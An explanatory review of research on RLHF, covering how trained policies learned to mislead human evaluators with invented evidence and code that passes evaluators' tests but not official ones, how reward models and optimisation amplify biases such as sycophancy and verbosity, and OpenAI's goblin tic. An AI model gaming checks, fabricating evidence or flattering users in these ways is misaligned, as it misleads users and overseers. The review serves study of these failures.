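If raters reward wrong answers that look right, a model trained on their ratings could learn to produce more of those answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on reading and programming tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

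The researchers trained two policies for the reading task, using a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments for one and a reward model based on Arena votes for the other. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Before → after RLHF | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
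|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained policies' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the specialised reward, evaluators were worse than chance at judging the answers. The policies' arguments had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more convincing. One policy gave made-up figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

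Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The code cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. Under those conditions, a policy can't learn to be right and can only become more persuasive.

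They repeated the training with the Arena reward, using a newer model and the full passages. On ICLR Blogposts, the conference's blog track, they report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Their experiments don't support their claim that the missing text fully explains the original result. In the original setup, accuracy fell as the reward rose. When they kept the new model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall, so something else they changed must have contributed.

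The critique covers only one of the three experiments in full and doesn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe flaw. The evidence that people accepted persuasive wrong answers therefore stands, but the study is a poor guide to how often normal training produces them. Chandna and colleagues accept that the general danger has already appeared in products trained on user feedback, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

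### Experts, time and tools

Better checking should reduce the error. If the rater in the earlier example spotted 90% of errors in hedged answers and 80% in confident ones, a confident wrong answer would beat a correct hedged one 10% of the time instead of 30%.

However, letting raters check answers isn't enough to ensure they catch errors. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to use Google or Wikipedia, but the workers still missed most of the errors. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

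Evaluators also had very little time in the reading task that Wen and colleagues used. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so people can evidently answer these questions given enough time. But the researchers didn't vary the time limit, so we don't know how much of the error an extra ten minutes would have removed.

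The programmers had relevant skills, a way to run the code and more time, and they earned more for correct judgements. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose. The original model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while the trained policy's could pass every test the evaluator wrote. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

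The quality of the check matters more than whether the rater has a tool, because a policy rewarded for passing a few predictable checks can learn to pass them without solving the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

Raters with a relevant degree should recognise more false claims, but even when they largely agree, they can be wrong.

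Adding raters helps only if most of them would choose correctly. Suppose five people judge independently and the majority decides. If each person has a 30% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer, that answer wins 16% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it wins 68% of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces errors on questions that people can check but increases them on questions that they can't.

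Developers could also use LLM judges to check answers, but in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the judges strongly preferred sycophantic answers. The judges' instructions matter too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down, although the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause this.

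A judge may do better if it assesses the user's claim before assessing the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a judge, and it matched human verdicts on inappropriate agreement in about 92% of 299 test cases. Three of the researchers supplied those verdicts and discussed the cases on which they disagreed, which is more care than most preference labels receive.

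## How reward models and training enlarge small biases

Many of the preferences described so far are mild, like raters' slight taste for the words that language models overuse. A mild preference can grow when the reward model gives a feature more weight than the raters did, and again when the policy, trained on that reward, starts using the feature routinely.

### Features that reward models favour more than people do

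Bharadwaj and colleagues tested which features reward models overvalue by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to create counterfactual pairs, using 100 questions for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the same answers.

The researchers report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's. A model can match people's skew and still have high miscalibration. If people prefer the version with a list in half of the pairs and a model prefers it only in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100%.

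| Feature | What the rewritten version has | Skew of the reward models | Skew of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Lists instead of prose | 89.5% | About the same |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much lower |
| Length | More words with the same content | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | Technical terms instead of plain words | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | More agreement and flattery | Slightly below people's | About 50% |

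Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly the amount of each feature correlated with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of these features, while the reward model was more likely to. This difference in direction is more informative than the difference in size, which the paper describes by calling the features nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices.

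The averages combine very different results for different biases. Reward models favored lists about as much as people did, and disagreed with people on only 12.6% of the pairs testing lists. Their skew on sycophancy was also close to people's. People usually rejected jargon, but reward models were nearly neutral on it, so the models had failed to learn a dislike rather than exaggerated a liking.

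People's figure for length is low, even though longer answers win most comparisons in ordinary preference data. The likely reason is that GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so the extra words were padding.

To find the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Jargon may accompany real expertise in natural answers, so labels can slightly favour it even if raters dislike jargon itself. However, the Skywork labels didn't come from the people who judged the rewritten pairs, so some of the mismatch may just be a difference between two groups of raters.

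The miscalibration figures also need caution. The published agreement rates imply that, leaving aside ties and split votes, all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, when random choices would produce agreement 25% of the time. The majority vote on many of these pairs was partly chance, and even an excellent reward model would often have disagreed with it. The skew figures are more reliable, because random errors in individual votes matter less to an overall rate, and the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% on length is too wide to be noise. Raters agreed far more often about vagueness, but those raters were three of the researchers, chosen because the questions required technical knowledge, and they knew what the test was for.

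### Repairing a reward model with added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Once jargon appears in many rejected answers, it is no longer a useful sign that an answer is the preferred one. The researchers trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary examples.

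Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for individual features were less even:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
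| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, where the reward models' skew was already close to people's, agreement seems to have got slightly worse, although the intervals include no change. The added pairs always penalise the feature, however much people like it. A developer who used this method on every suspected bias would train the reward model to score lists lower even when users find them helpful, so the developer would first need human judgements to show which features are overvalued.

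### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit its training data by learning rules that also hold for new answers, or by memorising particular pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with the English part of Community Alignment. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from the other five. The researchers could then compare two averages:

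memorisation = P(rater's choice, if the pair was in the training data) − P(rater's choice, if it wasn't)

Suppose a reward model gives the answer the rater chose a 95% probability when the pair was in its training data and 35% when it wasn't. The 60-point difference means that the model has memorized this label, while the general patterns it learned favour the other answer.

The pairs that the reward models had to memorise show that those rules favoured longer, more complex or more compliant answers. The models tended to predict when raters would choose such an answer, even without having trained on that pair, but they often predicted the choice of a short answer or a refusal correctly only after training on the pair itself. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the winning answer was a single word.

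A reward model can predict its training labels very well, including those that prefer a shorter or less compliant answer, and still favour length and compliance when it scores an answer that wasn't in the data. High accuracy on the training pairs therefore gives little protection during RLHF, because the policy writes new answers throughout training.

The models also learned patterns that came from how researchers had collected each dataset. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of the reward model's performance was which language model had written an answer. Because raters liked some language models more than others, a reward model could do well by recognising their styles. In Community Alignment, the reward models did noticeably worse on new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these participants had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven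 and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the drop.

Third, training greatly improved the models' performance on pairs in the training data where the rater strongly preferred one answer, but had little effect on similar pairs outside it. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misuse of memory, which they think a reward model should save for close and controversial comparisons. In PRISM, though, part of this pattern was built in, because the training objective used the size of the raters' preference. Community Alignment provides better evidence, because the same pattern appeared there even though the objective didn't include that information.

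The experiment probably overstates how much a commercial reward model memorises, because the researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data even though accuracy on new pairs peaked after one. The models had only a billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with three billion led to the same conclusions. The links between features and memorisation are also correlations, but they fit the counterfactual tests well. Both show that reward models can apply a rule of thumb from the training data in cases where people would not.

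### How optimisation multiplies a preference

Now suppose that the reward model has none of these faults and reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. Even then, training a policy enlarges them, as in the earlier example of numbered lists, and the size of the effect follows from the RLHF objective. For any one prompt, the policy has to divide its probability among possible answers. At the best division, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which means that

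r(y) − β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) )

has the same value for every answer y. Here π* is the optimal policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Rearranging gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The optimal policy thus multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

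Take a feature that appears in 20% of the starting model's answers and that raters favour 55 to 45 when the rest of the answer is the same. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the feature adds log(55/45), or about 0.20, to an answer's reward. If the rest of the reward is independent of the feature, it affects answers with and without the feature equally and cancels out, leaving

new odds = old odds × (55/45)^(1/β)

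The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is (55/45)^10, or 7.4, so the new odds are 1.86 and the new share is 65%. Halving β squares the multiplier. The last column shows the result if the reward model exaggerates the raters' preference to 65 to 35.

| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Share of answers with the feature, accurate reward model | Share of answers with the feature, exaggerating reward model |
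|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Dividing the reward by 0.1 has the same effect as counting the raters' preference ten times. It also multiplies the reward model's errors by ten, so if the model exaggerates a preference for some feature by an amount that looks modest in a table of win rates, that feature can appear in practically all answers instead of two-thirds of them.

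Optimisation also amplifies good features. If raters favour correct answers, the same formula makes correct answers more common, which is why RLHF works.

Real training departs from the formula because it usually stops short of the optimum and because a policy with limited capacity can't adjust every answer separately. The feature also may not be independent of an answer's other qualities. If answers with the feature tend to be worse in other respects and lose 0.20 of reward on average as a result, that loss roughly cancels the extra reward for the feature. If they tend to be better, the feature spreads faster than the table predicts.

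*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general condition under which training amplifies a bias, using agreement with a user's mistake as the example. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among answers that agree than among answers that correct the user. This amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards when optimisation is weak, but depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers when it is strong.

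A reward model that gives honest answers a higher average reward can still teach a policy to flatter. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers correct the user and the other half agree. The answers that correct the user all have a reward of 0. Of those that agree, nine in ten have a reward of −0.1, and one in ten is especially charming and has a reward of 0.5. Agreement then has a slightly lower average reward, −0.04. With β at 1, training reduces the share of answers that agree from 50% to 49.5%. With β at 0.1, the share rises to 94%, because the policy learns to write the charming kind.

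Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that went along with the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection chose sycophantic answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

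So on most prompts, the reward models pushed towards the truth. Whether a policy becomes more sycophantic overall depends on the mix of prompts and on how unsure the starting model is, since the formula predicts little change if the model almost never agrees with the mistake to begin with. That may help explain why preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons that Yang, Zehr and colleagues made. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but didn't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it.

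### When a higher reward means a worse answer

The formula above describes a policy that produces exactly what the reward model rewards, but it doesn't show whether the answers also get better. Checking this with people is expensive because they would have to rate new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were improving.

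At first, both scores rose. After a while, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

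Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. In this experiment, adding a KL penalty was like ending training sooner. The policy stopped earlier on the same curve, so the trade-off didn't improve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects for noise as much as for quality, so the gold score should rise half as much as the proxy score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be another cause. One possibility is that the proxy has systematic errors, such as a rule of thumb that holds for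 typical answers but fails for the unusual ones that a heavily trained policy produces.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and those with a tighter limit on KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

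Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the role of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe with a clean formula. They find that the gain in gold score grows roughly in proportion to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They derived this from a simplified model in which answers' true rewards are independent random draws, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation.

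Letting the policy drift further therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. Past that point, the data can't be used to tell which of the available answers are better, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

All of these experiments use a gold model in place of human raters and treat its scores as correct. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not any preferences that raters have and users don't share.

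### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how a small bias grew inside a commercial product. In November 2025, just after the release of GPT-5.1, staff were checking the model for verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare, so nobody was much alarmed.

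With GPT-5.4 the creatures became hard to ignore, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The model's instructions for "Nerdy" were to be playful and to undercut pretension. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

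The instructions for the Nerdy personality partly explain this, because a playful model may use odd metaphors. But mentions had been growing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training contributed. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without creature words. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher, and it did so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were, or whether the signal was based on human ratings.

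The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Reused training data probably spread the habit further. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. Some of the high-scoring answers mentioned goblins, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example data for GPT-5.5. Besides goblins and gremlins, the model overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its mentions of frogs were legitimate.

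The optimisation formula shows how this kind of reuse can enlarge a small bias. Suppose a tic appears in one answer in 1,000, the reward model favours it 55 to 45, and β is 0.1. One round of training raises its share to only 0.7%, which is easy to overlook. If the trained model's answers then become the examples for the next starting model, the KL penalty holds the policy near 0.7% rather than the original 0.1%. A second round brings the share to about 5%, and a third to 29%. The real goblin figures were surely different, since only some of the examples came from earlier models, but the same mechanism would make a tic more common with each release even if the reward did not change.

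OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to telling the model not to mention the creatures. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the ban also covers pigeons.

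OpenAI's evidence for this chain of events is strong but circumstantial. The company traced the words through its logs, rewards and data, but didn't publish an experiment in which it trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward. The habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which fits the explanation based on reused data, since the personality was gone but the examples were still there. A model can develop this habit without any notion of what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking, in which a model does act on such a notion, is a different problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that it grew over the course of one model's reinforcement learning.

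The increased use of the word "goblin" was easy to detect because the word is rare and a program can count it. The same process could make a model use more reassuring phrases or agree more readily, and no single answer would look strange enough for anyone to start counting.

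## Whether the answers people prefer help them

Even a perfect reward model could only give people the answers they choose. To find out whether those answers also help them, researchers have to record both how much people liked an answer and what happened when someone used it. Few experiments do both, and those that do differ mainly in whether people gave their opinion before using the answer, while using it, or after its consequences were known.

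### Choosing a plan, then using one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 126 people to answer 300 questions on a website called Planorama. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that required looking up several facts. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o had got wrong on its own. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that set out the steps without giving away any answers, and the researchers checked the plans by hand.

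Participants read the question and both plans, then picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. It showed the plan one step at a time and provided a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia. Participants had three minutes, and the site recorded how long they took and whether their first answer was right. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 runs, where a run is one person's attempt to answer a question with a plan.

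Nobody could use both plans for a question, because anyone who had finished with the first would already know the answer. A plan could therefore look better just because stronger participants happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates a skill θ for every participant and a difficulty β for every combination of question and plan. In simplified form:

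P(first answer correct) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and γ sets how strongly success depends on skill. Suppose γ is 1 and, for one question, plan A has a difficulty β of 0 and plan B has a β of 0.5. A participant with a skill of 0 gets plan A and has a 50% chance of success. Another, with a skill of 1.5, gets plan B and has a 73% chance. Plan B looks better only because the second participant is more skilled, as their results on other questions show. With plan A, the formula gives them an 82% chance. Since both plans are for the same question, any difference in β comes from the plans, and the one with the lower β is more helpful.

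The full model also uses the time participants took, but only when they answered correctly, because someone who takes a long time and gets the answer wrong may be confused or determined. Plain averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

The researchers then tested how often various signals identified the plan that had helped users more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
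|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Plans that six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

In the last row, the agent was GPT-4o, which followed the plans itself using similar tools. The reward models matched users' preferences 53–67% of the time, more often than they identified what helped users. They identified the plan that worked better for the agent only 35–43% of the time.

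Averaged over all 300 questions, users' preferences between these plans were right 53.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about six points. That is consistent with guessing, but also with a modest ability to spot the better plan. The agent's 62.7% on trivia is too high to be luck. The evidence is therefore a little less clear than Balepur and colleagues suggest when they say that the assumption that preferences reflect helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans.

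The labels for which plan was more helpful are also uncertain, because each plan had only eight or nine runs on average. If one plan truly led to success 75% of the time and the other 65%, ranking them by accuracy alone over eight runs each would give the right order only about 67% of the time, so even a perfect judge of plans would get about that score.

A second test avoids this problem because it doesn't require deciding which plan was better. Participants got a plan at random, so sometimes they used the one they had picked and sometimes the one they had rejected. Their accuracy and speed were mostly about the same either way, whereas people who can tell what suits them should do better with their own choice. The low scores in the table therefore can't be due to the majority vote hiding people's knowledge of which plan was better for them.

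Either people couldn't recognise the more helpful plan, or the two plans rarely differed enough to matter. In the second case, giving people the plan they prefer would not harm them. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices would learn very little about how to help people solve the questions.

### What misled users

The researchers tried to predict preferences and helpfulness from five simple features of a plan: the number of steps, the length of each step, overlap with the wording of the question, variety of vocabulary, and readability. These features explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences and 37–58% of the variation in the models' preferences. They explained only about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped users with trivia, and none with maths.

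Users preferred plans with fewer steps. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, which may make a plan seem relevant. In maths, they preferred repetitive wording, perhaps because a series of similar instructions looks well organised. Users were sometimes right to rely on such cues, since shorter trivia plans tended to help more. The models, however, preferred trivia plans with more steps.

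Balepur and colleagues also read through all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan, and found three recurring problems.

Some plans failed in ways that were hard to foresee. One question involved finding the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces originated. Users preferred a plan that did this in a single search, but when one participant tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. Everyone who used the other plan, which split the task into two searches, got the answer right.

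Other plans had appealing wording. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them typed its wording into the search box and reached the page for *John Carter*, the wrong film. Accuracy was 67% with the plan they preferred and 100% with the other.

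People may also prefer a familiar method that helps them less. In one maths problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-point baskets per game. Users had to find the average number of three-point baskets per game. Most preferred the plan that used season totals and divided by 15 at the end. The other plan divided first, giving 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three baskets. Both plans are correct, but the second keeps the numbers small, and 100% of users succeeded with it, compared with 30% for the first.

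Checking plans for correctness wouldn't have prevented most failures. In 100 failed runs with the least helpful plans, the most common problem was a correct step that the user or agent carried out badly. For example, one plan told users to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and a participant counted six letters instead of seven. Raters who read a plan can check whether its steps are valid, but they have to guess which steps someone else will get wrong.

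### Study aids and coding assistants

Balepur and another group of colleagues had found a similar mismatch a year earlier, in *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024). The mnemonics link a difficult word to an easier one that sounds like it. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app to learn vocabulary for the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam. When students got a word wrong, they saw one of two mnemonics for it and rated its helpfulness. The app then repeated the word until they could type its definition. It counted the attempts this took, which measured their learning, but only in the short term.

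In 50.7% of 73 pairs of mnemonics, the one with the higher average rating led to faster learning. When students compared two mnemonics directly, the preferred one led to faster learning in 40.7% of 59 pairs. A student's ratings also had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the number of attempts that student needed.

With so few pairs, the 40.7% figure could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that students prefer mnemonics that work worse. The direct comparisons also came from students who had just got the word right and no longer needed a mnemonic, which makes them more like hired raters than users. The number of attempts depends on the word's difficulty and the student's memory as well as the mnemonic, which could hide a weak relationship between ratings and learning.

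People might judge an assistant more accurately after working with it for a while. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, while others had a language model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured how long participants took to write code that passed hidden tests. To gauge preference, they recorded how often participants accepted suggested code or copied code from the chat, and asked them to rate the assistant's helpfulness at the end.

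| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI (400 seconds) | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama-34b seems to have saved people about a minute per task, yet it came last on every measure of preference. Participants complained that its suggestions had little to do with their code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers took about 10 seconds to arrive, compared with 5 for the other two models. Users' ratings may accurately reflect these annoyances even if the model helped them finish sooner.

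The evidence for a mismatch depends heavily on this one model. Its chat users finished tasks 22.8% faster than those of CodeLlama-7b, a clear difference, but its time saving compared with no AI wasn't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 was both the most popular of the three models and the one that saved the most time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but three models are too few to show much about whether the two correlate. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

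Participants also rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete, even though they performed about equally well with both. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later and offered only as chat, got the highest rating (6.9, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5 chat), but its users were no faster than those who chatted with GPT-3.5.

Programmers often accept suggested code just to see it properly laid out and then delete it, so accepting a suggestion is a hasty judgement. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which was consistent with how much time each model saved. Whether programmers kept the code was therefore a better indication of benefit than whether they first accepted it.

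### Advice that feels right

Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel can't test the advice the way they could test a program, so they may judge it mostly by how it makes them feel.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two AI models over eight exchanges. The sycophantic model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, according to the study's 2025 preprint. The other model disapproved of them.

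After the live conversations, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale and were more likely to say they would use the model again. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger changes in the same directions.

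These outcomes are self-reported intentions. The closest evidence to observed behaviour is an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. Nobody recorded whether any real relationship improved.

One of the experiments also shows that people can rate an answer higher without being affected by it differently. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the texts were identical. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

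Whether the criticism benefited people is less certain. The Reddit verdicts give some reason to think an apology was due in the imagined disputes, but nobody heard the other side in the live conversations, and some participants may have been right. Someone who drops a fair complaint because an AI disapproved may not be better off. The experiments also had no neutral model for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. So we can't tell how much of the gap came from support making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing.

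Hall and Hart did include an ordinary chatbot in a similar experiment, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to a Korean article about it by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

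Participants reported their own learning, but Hall and Hart observed the length and depth of the replies, which they treat as signs of mental effort. People may also write more when they feel they have to defend themselves. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects on enjoyment and depth of engagement as the validating one, so someone who never asked for validation may get it by default and have less reason to think the problem through.

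These conversations were short, but *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. If use is a sign of preference, the people who liked the chatbot most did worst, though lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, and neither had a significant effect.

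### Rating an answer after its consequences

If people misjudge answers because they can't foresee the results, developers could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. A shopper needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three products, but the shopper can't and has to ask. The researchers calculated the shopper's true utility from what they bought:

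- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
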